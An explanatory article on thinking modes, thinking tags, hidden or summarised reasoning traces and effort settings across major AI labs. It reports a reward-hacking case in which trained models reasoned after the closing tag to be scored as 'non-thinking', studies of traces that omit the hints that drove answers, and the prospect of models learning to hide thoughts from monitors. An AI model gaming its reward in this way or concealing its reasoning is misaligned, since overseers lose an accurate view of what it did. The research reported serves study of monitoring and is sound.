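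With thinking turned off, 99.9% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers to open-ended questions contained at least one visible reasoning step. A single short step was enough to count, so the figure does not measure how much visible reasoning the answers contained. Across the six models in the study, visible reasoning was less common on multiple-choice questions and least common on yes-or-no questions. Difficulty does not fully explain this, because the models also gave bare answers more readily when the researchers rewrote the same questions to include possible answers.

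The researchers then told the models to give only the answer. In the five models whose thinking they could turn off completely, the share of responses to open-ended questions that contained only an answer rose from almost zero to roughly 40%. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15 points. Most responses still included more than the answer, and the text that the instruction did remove seems to have been helping the models answer correctly.

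### When the reward depends on the tag

In all these tests, a person chose the mode. Some researchers instead train models to choose the mode themselves, so that they can skip the long trace on easy questions. A common method is to give a larger reward for a correct answer in non-thinking mode. The training program usually identifies the mode from the tags alone. If the response begins with the closing tag, the program records it as non-thinking.

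This creates a loophole, which Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, describe in a 2025 method called AutoThink. Its basic reward rule gives 1 for a correct thinking answer and 0 for a wrong one, but 2 for a correct non-thinking answer and −1 for a wrong one. Suppose a model has probability p of solving a problem if it reasons at length. If it reasons inside the trace, its expected reward is p. If it closes the tag first and then does exactly the same reasoning, its expected reward is

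2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

which is larger than p whenever p is above one half. A model with an 80% chance of success would expect 0.8 for reasoning in the trace and 1.4 for reasoning after it. If a short answer without the reasoning would be right only half the time, its expected reward is 0.5. The most profitable behaviour is to reason at length and have the response recorded as non-thinking.

After AutoThink's first training stage, the model still reasoned in responses recorded as non-thinking. On AIME 2024, these responses averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for the thinking ones. In one non-thinking response, the model closed the thinking tag immediately, then wrote "Wait" and "Alternatively", and later produced a second closing tag before reaching the correct answer. AutoThink's later stages reduced the non-thinking average to 4,537 tokens.

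A fixed length limit for non-thinking answers helps only partly, because questions need different amounts of space. A limit loose enough for an AIME solution would let a model reason at great length about 1 + 1. Gan and colleagues set a separate limit for each question. They train with GRPO, so they have a group of responses to each question, some of which use the thinking mode. After the closing tag, a thinking response normally contains a tidy write-up of the solution. The program averages the length of these write-ups and doubles it:

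limit = 2 × average number of tokens after the closing tag in the thinking responses

If none of the responses used the thinking mode, the limit is 1,000 tokens. The rewards are then:

| Response | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 1 | 0 |
| Non-thinking, within the limit | 2 | −1 |
| Non-thinking, over the limit | −2 | −2 |

One example problem in the paper is to write 3 + 1/(3 + 1/(3 + 1/3)) as a fraction in lowest terms and add the numerator and denominator. Working outwards from the innermost part gives 10/3, then 33/10, then 109/33, so the answer is 109 + 33 = 142. The original model produced a 1,342-token trace followed by a 479-token write-up. If 479 were the average, the limit would be 958. A correct thinking response would score 1. The model that Gan and colleagues trained answered correctly in non-thinking mode with 579 tokens, which would score 2. A response that closed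 the tag first and then included the same 1,342 tokens of thought and 479 of solution would total 1,821 tokens and score −2, even with the right answer.

To test the limit, the researchers also trained a model with the basic rule. After 100 steps, 3.9% of its non-thinking responses contained words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", and after 500 steps 94.2% did. With the limit, 5.1% did after 500 steps. Because the two runs differed in their reward rule, this is strong evidence that the basic rule caused the mislabelling.

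The limit also made the model more efficient. Across five mathematics benchmarks, average output fell from 12,736 tokens to 5,893 and accuracy rose from 37.0% to 41.0%. Non-thinking responses averaged 837 tokens. On AIME 2024, however, the model used the non-thinking mode only 1.7% of the time, so most of the reduction there came from shorter thinking responses.

Even under this rule, a "non-thinking" model can still work through a problem step by step. The 579-token response to the fraction problem is far longer than the final answer alone, but the rule allows it because it is about as long as an ordinary written solution. The limit discourages long exploration after the closing tag.

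These results come from small models trained on mathematics, mainly one with 1.5 billion parameters, and they do not show that any commercial model learned to exploit its tags in this way. When the user controls the switch, the model gets no bonus for choosing a mode. But if a developer rewards correct answers while thinking is off, the reward still encourages the model to put its steps in the answer, as it does for an ordinary chat model.

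### Qwen3 Instruct 2507, a model without a thinking mode

Qwen later offered separate Instruct and Thinking models in place of the switch. The number 2507 in their names stands for July 2025. In its model card for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, Qwen states that the model supports only non-thinking mode and does not produce thinking tags. The same card gives these accuracy figures, in percent:

| Model | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
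|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, non-thinking | 19.1 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, non-thinking | 21.6 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 47.4 | 62.0 |

The new Instruct model scored more than twice as high on AIME as an earlier hybrid with over seven times as many parameters. *Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507*, a page from Featherless, a company that hosts open models, lists a score of 81.3% on the same exam for the Thinking version. The Instruct model's score was therefore almost halfway between those of the old non-thinking mode and a dedicated reasoning model.

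Accuracy figures don't show how much text a model wrote to reach its answers. Benjamin Marie, who writes a newsletter about running AI models cheaply, looked at the text itself. In *Disable "Thinking," Still Get Thousands of Tokens* (2026), he reports that Qwen3 Instruct writes thousands of tokens on an AIME-style problem before it gives an answer, including questions to itself, hesitations and abandoned attempts. He saw the same behaviour in several other recent Instruct models and found it hard to suppress. Marie calls this a "hidden" reasoning budget, though the text is visible in the response and is hidden only in the sense that a buyer would not expect it from the name "Instruct".

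Marie built a test called AIME-Instruct to find out how much these models depend on the extra text. It uses the ordinary AIME problems with a new prompt and rules meant to isolate non-thinking behaviour, and it runs each model with no token limit and under several limits. He tested the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 Instruct 2507, Ministral 3 Instruct, RNJ-1 and OLMo 3 Instruct, and compared them with older models such as Llama 3.1 8B and the early Qwen3 hybrids with thinking off. His main finding is that many Instruct models need substantial written reasoning to solve AIME problems, and that the amount varies widely between models. As a result, two Instruct models of the same size can have very different running costs.

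Marie also suggests a practical use for such measurements. If a model usually succeeds within about 10,000 tokens, a developer could stop it at 15,000, assuming that an answer still unfinished by then will probably never arrive. He admits that this is a strong assumption. The limit would also stop the model on any problem it could have solved with more time.

Longer answers may not account for all of Qwen3 Instruct's improvement. Wang and colleagues found that the original Qwen3-4B, with thinking off, already averaged 4,636 tokens on AIME 2024 but scored only 20.67%. The 2507 version may write even more, or its additional training may have improved the reasoning steps. Comparing the two versions at the same token limit would help separate these explanations.

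## What thinking tags and displayed traces reveal

AutoThink's training program identified the mode from the tags alone, so it could record thousands of tokens of reasoning as non-thinking. Readers of a model's output can make similar mistakes. Thinking tags are ordinary text, and a model may write them for several reasons. In many products, the company also replaces or removes the text between them.

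### Three origins of the same tag

The simplest way to get thinking tags is to tell an ordinary instruct model to put its working between two markers and its answer after them. Most current models will do this without special training. In 2024, for example, Anthropic instructed Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write short passages between "antThinking" tags.

Fine-tuning can also teach the format. If every sample answer begins with a tagged passage, the model learns to start that way even without being asked. The smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs learned the tags along with the reasoning. But a model can also learn to write the tags with nothing between them, as Qwen's hybrid models did.

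Rewards in reasoning training shape both the thinking tags and the text between them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's training gave equal weight to separate rewards for correct format and correct answers. If each is worth one point, a wrong answer with proper tags earns as much as a correct answer without them.

DeepSeek prompted R1-Zero to use the same tags throughout training, while the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The tags are therefore very weak evidence of how well the model can solve problems. During training, the word "wait" suddenly became more common in the text between the tags, and an intermediate version interrupted its algebra to write "an aha moment I can flag here". DeepSeek had not fine-tuned this model on sample answers, so the habit of interrupting itself must have come from the rewards and whatever the model had learned in pretraining.

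R1, the model DeepSeek offered to the public, had a more mixed education. DeepSeek first fine-tuned it on thousands of examples with a conversational style of thinking. It then added a reward for keeping to one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

DeepSeek rewarded R1 for the share of words in its reasoning trace that were in the target language. If the target was English, a 1,000-word trace with 900 English words received a reward of 0.9. This reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer a readable trace. In a later stage, a reward model also checked the entire response, including the trace, for harmful content. R1's trace is readable partly because DeepSeek trained for readability.

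The finished text alone doesn't show which of these methods produced the tags. Someone who can run the model can narrow it down by removing the request for tags from the prompt. If the tags still appear, and the chat template isn't inserting them, training must have taught the model to write them. This test doesn't show whether the model learned to do so by imitating examples or by being rewarded.

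### Full, hidden and summarised traces

Like DeepSeek with R1, Anthropic showed users the full trace when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) explains that a visible trace helps users understand and check answers. Anthropic's researchers had also used contradictions between a model's thinking and its answers to look for deception. The company had not given the thinking its usual character training, so it warned that the trace might seem detached and contain poorly developed ideas. In rare cases it encrypted harmful passages and showed users a notice instead.

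Five months earlier, OpenAI had decided to hide o1's trace, partly to keep the option of monitoring it. OpenAI argued that monitoring works only if the model writes freely, so it could not train the model to make its trace follow company policy or please users. Without that training, the trace might contain things OpenAI did not want users to see. OpenAI also cited user experience and competitive advantage. It acknowledged that hiding the trace had disadvantages, and tried to compensate by teaching o1 to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

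Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean preventing rivals from training on o1's reasoning, and as a developer who builds on these models, he objected to the decision to hide it. The conflict in OpenAI's monitoring argument is real. DeepSeek, for example, trained R1's trace to be readable and harmless, which makes it more suitable for display but could also make it less candid. As Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows, a company can publish a trace without changing its style much, if it accepts the risks.

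Anthropic switched from showing full reasoning traces to showing summaries with Claude 4 in 2025. A different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never sees it. Anthropic's guide from that June says summaries prevent misuse without reducing the benefits of thinking. The guide does not specify the misuse, but when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it warned that attackers could study a visible trace to find better ways around the model's safeguards. Customers pay for every token of the original trace, however short the summary is.

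According to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, as it stood in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview left out the summary as well by default. The response still contains a thinking block, the part reserved for the trace, but its text field is empty. An encrypted copy of the full trace goes with it so that the model can continue its reasoning later in the conversation. The customer pays the same price, and Anthropic says the main benefit is that the answer starts to arrive sooner.

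By 2026 the companies openly cited distillation as a reason for these controls. Models trained on R1's outputs had shown that traces are valuable training data. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the company encrypts its thinking blocks to prevent unauthorised distillation. Users could still get around the encryption, so Anthropic added more checks for its newer models, starting with API accounts created from 31 August 2026. OpenAI discards a model's earlier reasoning when a conversation moves to another organisation or a less capable model, which it describes as one of its safeguards against distillation.

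Anthropic also says that preventing distillation matters for safety, because a copied model can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. Protecting the trace also serves the company's commercial interests, and it has not said publicly how much each reason counted.

### What the three companies show in late 2026

All three companies now have similar documentation for developers. OpenAI's guide from November 2026 covers GPT-6.2, Anthropic's *Thinking* from the same month covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, and Google's *Gemini thinking* from October covers Gemini 4 Argon. The table shows what a developer receives through each company's API, the interface that lets other software use the model.

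| Company | By default | On request | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The answer, without a summary | A summary, on models that support it | Not shown |
| Anthropic (newer models) | The answer, with an empty thinking block if the model thought | A summary by a different model | Encrypted |
| Google | The answer, without a summary | A summary, in most cases | Encrypted |

Like the other two companies, Google charges for the full trace even though its API outputs only a summary, according to the June 2026 version of Google's *Gemini thinking*. Anthropic warns that several of its recent models may refuse requests to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer.

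Readers can easily mistake a summary of a model's reasoning for the reasoning itself. Google Cloud's *Thinking* includes a sample summary for the equation x² + 4x + 4 = 0, which presents lines such as "My gut tells me to try factoring" and "Bingo?" as the model's thoughts. The same page first says that users of Google's Agent Studio can view the "full thinking process", but later calls what they see there a summary. By contrast, anyone who runs an open-weight model such as R1 can read everything it writes.

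### How well a trace explains the answer

Even a full trace may explain the answer poorly. The model may not have used the trace, or something missing from the trace may have influenced the answer.

*Ceiling of a Task* showed, by erasing models' written steps, that models depend on those steps in some tasks. But a trace can also contain steps that contribute nothing.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested whether reasoning traces mention what influenced a model's answer. Its researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model chose B without the hint but switched to C when the hint pointed to C, the hint very probably caused the switch, so an honest account of the choice should mention it. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's did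 so 39% of the time.

The hints in this experiment were easy to use, however. A model can adopt a suggested option without working anything out, so it has little need to write about the hint. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made this objection in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It repeated the experiment with hints that took several steps to use, and found that the models almost always wrote out how they used them. A trace is therefore better evidence about a long calculation than about a simple bias towards one option.

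A trace can also be useful to a monitor even if it is incomplete. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that looking for misbehaviour in the chain of thought can be "far more effective" than watching a model's actions and outputs alone. Anthropic said that it could not use monitoring of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking to make strong arguments that the model was safe. These claims are compatible, because a monitor may catch many problems and still miss some. A clean trace is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a suspicious trace is of misbehaviour.

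Anthropic also raised what it called the much more speculative possibility that models might learn to hide thoughts if they found out during training that people would see them. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* offers some reassurance, because a model that has difficulty controlling what it writes in its trace should also have difficulty keeping something out of it. This finding applies to the models OpenAI tested and may not hold for newer ones.

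Summaries add another source of error. Anthropic's researchers could search the full traces for any mention of a hint. If a summary doesn't mention the hint, a customer cannot tell whether the reasoning model never mentioned it or the summarising model left it out. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a summary may do that and still omit a single revealing sentence from a long trace.

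### Reflection 70B

Thinking tags can also make a model look more capable than it is. On 5 September 2024, a week before o1 appeared, Matt Shumer, chief executive of the start-up HyperWrite, announced a model, Reflection 70B. Air Street Press' *Reflections on Reflection* describes it as a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with separate phases for reasoning and reflection, meant to let it correct errors before the user saw them. Tags marked these phases in its output. Shumer's team claimed a score of over 99% on GSM8K. The start-up Glaive, in which Shumer had invested, supplied the synthetic training data.

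According to The Decoder's *World's best open-source model falls short of promised performance* (2024), Shumer said the model could compete with top closed systems such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The article also describes a screenshot he supplied, in which the model is asked which planet is closest to the sun. It first answers Venus, then identifies the mistake in its reflection phase and gives Mercury as its final answer.

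The screenshot alone cannot show that reflection made the model more accurate, even though the model appears to catch its own mistake. If the fine-tuning examples contained mistakes followed by corrections, the model would have learned to write both. It might have answered Mercury immediately if it had not learned to reflect. A fair test would compare its scores with those of the original Llama model, or with its own scores when it skips the reflection.

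Outside evaluators could not reproduce the claimed scores. Five days after the launch, Shumer apologized, saying "I got ahead of myself", as Davison reports in *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices*. Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, also admitted that the scores had not been reproducible, according to Tom's Guide's *The Reflection 70B model held huge promise for AI*. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* says that nearly a month after the launch, Chaudhary published a post-mortem and materials that let others test the model and the training process. Shumer then acknowledged that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported".

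Some critics accused the developers of fraud, but a mistake in the original testing could also explain the failed replications. The failed replications do show that the tags and visible self-corrections were no evidence for the reported scores. HyperWrite had checked its training data for overlap with the benchmark questions, but this check addresses only one way a score can be misleading.

The failure also provides little evidence about whether models can learn useful reflection. R1-Zero's accuracy rose as it began to write reflective text during training that rewarded correct answers. Reflection 70B learned from synthetic examples, and the evidence that this improved its accuracy did not hold up.

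### What the presence or absence of a tag shows

If someone runs an open-weight model and sees its whole output, text inside thinking tags before the answer shows that the model wrote that text first and could use it when answering. It does not show that the model was trained to reason, that it used the text, or that the answer is right.

A thinking block from a commercial API is harder to interpret because any readable text in it may be a summary. On several recent Claude models, the text may instead be a progress update, a short note to the user about what the model is doing between uses of a tool such as a file editor. Anthropic returns these notes as thinking blocks, and a developer who has requested summaries cannot distinguish them from summarised reasoning.

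The meaning of an empty thinking block depends on the company. When a Claude model skips thinking on a simple request, Anthropic's API produces no thinking block, so an empty block in a response without tools indicates that the model wrote a trace and the company withheld it. Google's API includes an encrypted signature in every thought step, even if the model did very little reasoning, so a thought step without a summary is much weaker evidence of a withheld trace. OpenAI's o3 sometimes returned no summary even when the developer had asked for one. According to a reply in the thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* on the company's developer forum, this was expected under certain conditions, particularly when the request included tools.

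A response may also lack a thinking block because the developer turned thinking off or the model skipped it. If a developer changes the thinking setting partway through a task that uses tools, Anthropic's API can turn thinking off for that request without reporting an error.

The answer itself may still contain reasoning. Google Cloud warns that when developers set the thinking budget of Gemini 2.5 Flash to zero, "reasoning-style text might still be present" in the output. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5 occasionally puts internal XML tags in its visible answers when thinking is turned off.

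A missing tag means only that the reader did not receive a marked trace. The model may still have written its steps in the answer or in text that the company withheld. The number of reasoning tokens on the bill is usually a better guide to withheld text than the tags are.

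## How labs name models, modes and effort settings

Customers choose among model names, modes and effort levels. OpenAI and DeepSeek at first sold reasoning under a separate name, while Anthropic let customers switch it on or off in a single model. OpenAI later added a router, software that selects which model or mode handles a request. Many current models adjust how long they reason, within limits the customer sets.

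### Separate names, and the case for one model

With a separate name such as o1 or DeepSeek-R1, buyers know to expect a longer wait and a larger bill, and they can keep an ordinary model for everything else. But the name also suggests that the two are different kinds of model. In DeepSeek's case this was misleading, because the company built R1 and its chat model V3 on the same base model, and V3 learned some of its behavior from an internal version of R1.

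When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it argued against a separate line of reasoning models. *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) compares the model to a person, who uses one brain for both quick replies and deep reflection. It concludes that reasoning belongs inside a company's leading models, not in "a separate model entirely", and adds that users would find a single model more seamless.

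The comparison with a brain is only an analogy, but Qwen3 gives it some support because it often keeps reasoning after the user turns thinking off. The best evidence against it is the interference between modes in the hybrid models that Wang and colleagues trained, especially the Llama one.

Anthropic charged the same rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with or without thinking mode, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and counted thinking as output. At those rates, a 500-token answer cost 0.75 cents without thinking and 15.75 cents, or 21 times as much, after 10,000 tokens of thinking. Developers could cap the thinking at any number of tokens up to 128,000. People on Anthropic's free plan didn't get the thinking mode, so two users of the same model might not have had the same options.

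In Anthropic's own tests, too, a model could write out its reasoning with extended thinking turned off. Anthropic reported a main result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, with "no extended thinking". The model scored 63.7% on the 489 problems that Anthropic's systems could run. The label was accurate about the product setting, but the model also had a "planning tool". In its notes on another benchmark, Anthropic explains that it encouraged the model to write down its thoughts in this tool as it worked.

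Anthropic's announcement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a footnote on the name that reads, in full, "Lesson learned on naming." The footnote probably refers to the previous model, an upgrade that had kept its predecessor's name. The announcement calls that upgrade "Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new)" to distinguish it from the original.

### OpenAI's router and its successors

OpenAI adopted a single name in a different way. In February 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company disliked its long menu of models as much as its users did. GPT-5, released in ChatGPT that August, combined a fast model with a slower reasoning model and used a router to choose between them for each request.

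The router spared users a decision, but it also made the name less informative. Suppose the fast model solves 60% of a set of problems and the reasoning model solves 90%. If the router sends 30 problems out of 100 to the reasoning model, and picks them without regard to difficulty, the combined score will be

0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 60% = 69%

A change to the router could raise or lower this score even if both models stayed the same. A tester who knew only the name "GPT-5" couldn't tell whether a model or the router had changed.

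By December 2025, OpenAI was offering GPT-5.2 in Instant, Thinking and Pro versions. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2* (2025) lists their API names as "gpt-5.2-chat-latest", "gpt-5.2" and "gpt-5.2-pro" respectively. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, the default effort setting for "gpt-5.2" was "none", which OpenAI offered for faster responses. A developer who called the Thinking version without choosing an effort level therefore got it with reasoning switched off. The earlier o3 had offered only low, medium and high effort.

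In August 2026, OpenAI moved closer to the position Anthropic had argued for 18 months earlier. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that one model would now produce both instant answers and deeper reasoning for Plus and Pro subscribers, with a slider to set how much thought goes into each response. Free users got a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with a Think button for harder questions. OpenAI wanted higher effort to feel like the model was taking extra time, "not like you're switching to a different model".

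However, the update created a new ambiguity by leaving two versions with the name GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tuned the new version for everyday conversation and released it only in ChatGPT's Chat section. Work and Codex, the sections for longer projects and programming, kept the existing version. OpenAI reported that, on financial, medical and legal questions, the Chat version gave 68% fewer responses containing factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant. A programmer using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex can't assume that this figure applies there.

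### DeepSeek's merger and Qwen's split

DeepSeek and Qwen changed course within a few weeks of each other in 2025, in opposite directions.

In August 2025, DeepSeek combined its two model lines into one with V3.1, which it introduced as "one model, two modes" (DeepSeek, 2025). It dropped the R1 name from its app, where a button called DeepThink now switched the thinking mode on and off. The company had trained V3's base model on another 840 billion tokens to handle longer texts. DeepSeek said the thinking mode was faster than the latest version of R1, and described the release as a first step towards agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps.

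The API kept two names, though. A request to "deepseek-chat" went to V3.1 in non-thinking mode, and one to "deepseek-reasoner" went to the same model in thinking mode. Developers' software therefore kept working without changes. But "deepseek-reasoner" had previously pointed to R1, so a researcher who recorded that name without the date could not later tell which model had produced the results. A newcomer would also reasonably assume that the two names referred to two models.

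DeepSeek still offers both modes in one model. Lei and colleagues, for example, turned thinking off in DeepSeek-V4-Flash for their 2026 study of visible reasoning.

Qwen launched Qwen3 as a family of hybrids in April 2025. In July it began releasing separate Instruct and Thinking models, and said that after discussions with users it had decided to train the two separately to get the best quality from each. Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, called this a reversal of the April approach. Qwen's reason fits the interference between modes that Wang and colleagues later measured. The new models' better scores don't prove that separate training improved quality, because Qwen may have improved the training in other ways at the same time.

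Separate training didn't make the Thinking model better at everything. Willison gave the 30-billion-parameter Thinking model two of his usual tests and compared the results with those of its Instruct partner, released a day earlier. The Thinking model's version of the game Space Invaders was better in that it worked. But its drawing of a pelican on a bicycle was worse, even though its trace seemed to cover the position of each part carefully. Two prompts are too few for a general comparison, but they show that the "Thinking" label describes how a model works and doesn't guarantee a better result.

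Willison ran these tests on Qwen's chat site, where he chose a model listed as "Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507" and selected its "reasoning" option. The site presented two separately trained models as if they were one hybrid. DeepSeek's API did the reverse that summer, offering one model under two names, so a customer guessing at the underlying system from the menu would have been wrong in both cases.

Qwen did not keep thinking and non-thinking models separate across its whole range. The Qwen3.5 models that Ning and colleagues tested in 2026 had an on-off switch for thinking, like the first Qwen3 models, so Qwen has changed its position on hybrids twice in about a year.

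### From token budgets to effort levels

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's token budget was only an upper limit. Anthropic warned in its guide for later models that Claude might not use the whole budget, especially above 32,000 tokens. With Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the company recommended a new setting called adaptive thinking instead, but kept budgets as an outdated option. From Opus 4.7 onwards, the API returns an error if a developer sets a budget.

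Under adaptive thinking, the model works out for each request whether to think and for how long. A simple factual question may get an immediate answer, and a difficult one later in the same conversation may get a long trace. The developer influences this through an effort setting. Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking*, as it stood in July 2026, describes five levels:

| Effort level | How Claude thinks |
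|---|---|
| low | As little as possible, and not at all on simple tasks where speed matters |
| medium | Moderately, and sometimes not at all on simple requests |
| high | Almost always, and deeply on complex tasks |
| xhigh | Always, with extended exploration |
| max | Always, with no constraint on depth |

Anthropic recommends adaptive thinking for workloads that mix trivial and difficult requests, and for long tasks in which some steps need more thought than others. A fixed budget suits such work poorly because a developer would have to guess the difficulty of every request in advance. However, adaptive thinking makes costs harder to predict. Anthropic calls effort "soft guidance", so the only firm limit is the maximum length of the whole output, including the thinking. If that limit is too low, the model can use all of it on thinking and stop before it starts the answer.

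Google made a similar change with Gemini 3 by introducing thinking levels. Developers could give its earlier models a budget in tokens, and Google Cloud says the levels simplify this. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes the levels as "relative guidelines" and does not guarantee a number of tokens. The API returns an error if a developer sends both a level and a budget to a Gemini 3 model.

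Companies use similar names for their effort levels, but the settings control different things. According to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 guide, its effort setting controls how many reasoning tokens the model writes before it answers. Google's thinking level sets the maximum depth of thinking. Anthropic's effort setting covers the entire response. According to the company's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, the setting also affects how many files Claude reads, how much it checks its work, and how far it gets through a long task before it asks the user a question. Claude might therefore score lower at low effort because it read fewer files, not because it reasoned worse.

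Default effort levels vary too, even within one company. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort, while Claude Fable 5.2 defaults to high. Anthropic warns that a developer who switches from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 without setting the level will see different costs, response times and results.

According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 does not think unless a developer turns thinking on, whereas its successor, Opus 5, thinks adaptively unless the developer turns it off. Someone who compared the two at their default settings might credit the whole improvement to the new model, even though some of it could come from thinking.

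Users can also steer adaptive thinking with ordinary words. Anthropic suggests adding "Please think hard before responding" to encourage it, or "Answer directly without deliberating" to suppress it. The effect depends on the exact wording and on the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* reports that instructions to answer directly usually worked on Fable 5.1 but did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above.

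### When a different model answers

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, so a user who chose Fable 5 could receive an answer from the weaker model.

According to Anthropic, safety classifiers, which are programs that look for certain kinds of risky request, can decline a request to the current version, Fable 5.2. Developers can set the API to retry declined requests automatically on Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. Otherwise, they receive a refusal. If someone tries to extract Fable 5.2's internal reasoning, the API returns the refusal without trying another model.

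The substitute doesn't receive any of the thinking that Fable 5.2 did earlier in the conversation. It may also have different defaults. If a request doesn't specify a thinking setting, Fable 5.2 will think adaptively, but Opus 4.8 won't think at all unless the retry system adds the setting. The customer could then get a less capable model and a less thorough mode at once.

None of this matters for most everyday requests. It matters most when someone tests Fable 5.2 on subjects its classifiers cover. If automatic retry is on, the score may combine results from two or three models. If it is off, refusals may make a capable model look weak. Either score would describe the product accurately but be misleading about the model.

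Anthropic also sells what is in effect the same ability under two names, which indicate who may use the model rather than how it reasons. It says Claude Mythos 5.2 has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2, but it provides Mythos only to organisations it has verified, for example through a programme for cybersecurity work. The two models have the same prices, effort levels and default settings.

A company can also replace the model behind a label without changing the label. Digital Matters' *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) notes that new conversations in ChatGPT's Work section moved to GPT-6.2 automatically if the user had left the model on "Default". Existing conversations might show an invitation to switch, and the Chat section kept its older models.

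### The flagships in late 2026

The newest model names indicate little about reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for a customer's "hardest projects" and Sol for everyday work. Both models reason, so customers choose between them based on task difficulty and price. Google's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available for developers* (2026) introduces Carbon as the company's strongest model and highlights cybersecurity and long tasks. Some companies that write about Carbon or resell it still call it a reasoning model, including Real Python in its programming tutorial *Gemini 4 Carbon Explained* and ngrok in *Gemini 4 Carbon is in AI Gateway* (2026).

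| Model | How a developer controls reasoning | Can the developer turn it off? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Effort level | No |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Five effort levels, with "high" as the default | No, but the model may skip thinking on a simple request |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Thinking level for each request | Unclear |

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers who relied on the settings "none" or "minimal" to use "low" instead. The advice covers both Astra and Sol, which suggests that Sol's reasoning can't be turned off either. For a new project, OpenAI recommends starting at medium. Astra and Fable 5.2 both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, but the cost of an answer may still differ, because the two may write very different amounts at their usual settings.

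The closest guide to Gemini 4 Carbon is the previous generation. Google Cloud states that developers cannot turn thinking off in Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the smaller Gemini 3 models, such as Gemini 3 Flash, have a level called "minimal". According to *Gemini が考えています*, the Japanese edition of Google's developer guide, this level behaves like no thinking for most requests but does not guarantee that thinking is off. The model may still think a little about a complex programming task.

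Google's Gemini app has a simpler version of the same control. According to GadgetBond's *Google rolls out three new thinking levels to Gemini* (2026), in October Google began replacing the app's Extended Thinking option with a choice of Low, Medium and High. The new labels present thinking as a matter of degree rather than an extra.

Smaller and cheaper models are more likely to let developers turn reasoning off, but a model's name doesn't reliably show whether it does. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra as models that accept "none" as an effort setting. GPT-6.1 Sol does not, although its name differs from GPT-6 Sol's only in the version number. For GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the choice of setting can also depend on which OpenAI interface a developer uses. Chat Completions, the older interface, lets these models call a developer's own functions only if effort is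 set to "none", while the newer Responses interface lets them reason and use tools together.

Anthropic's smaller models differ in whether developers can turn thinking off. Claude Haiku 5.5 allows it, but only at high effort or below. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejects the "disabled" setting but offers "between_tools", which stops the model from thinking before it starts to answer. If the request involves no tools, the response contains only ordinary text, as it would with thinking disabled. A table that recorded only whether each model accepts "disabled" would therefore wrongly imply that Sonnet 5.5 can't answer without thinking first.

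### Stated reasons and inferred motives

The companies have mostly cited speed, cost, quality and simplicity as reasons for these decisions. OpenAI offered the "none" setting for quicker responses, Google wanted simpler controls, and Qwen wanted better results from each mode. Anthropic said its token budget let customers trade speed and cost against quality. These explanations are believable because long reasoning is slow and expensive, and customers can test several of them by timing responses and comparing bills.

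Observers can only infer a marketing motive, though the companies' own wording gives some grounds for doing so. When Anthropic announced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it argued that reasoning should not be a separate kind of model, but it also called the product "the first hybrid reasoning model on the market", which used the same argument to set it apart from its rivals. Anthropic added that it had focused less on mathematics and programming contests than on the tasks businesses care about. That may well have been a sound decision about training, but it also gave readers a reason not to judge the model by the contests for which o1 and R1 had become known.

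Labels can also affect which models a lab compares its own with. In mathematics, DeepSeek compared V3 only with "non-o1-like models". This was reasonable for a chat model, but V3 had some reasoning training, and the models it was compared with may have had less. That does not show that DeepSeek limited the comparison to gain an advantage.

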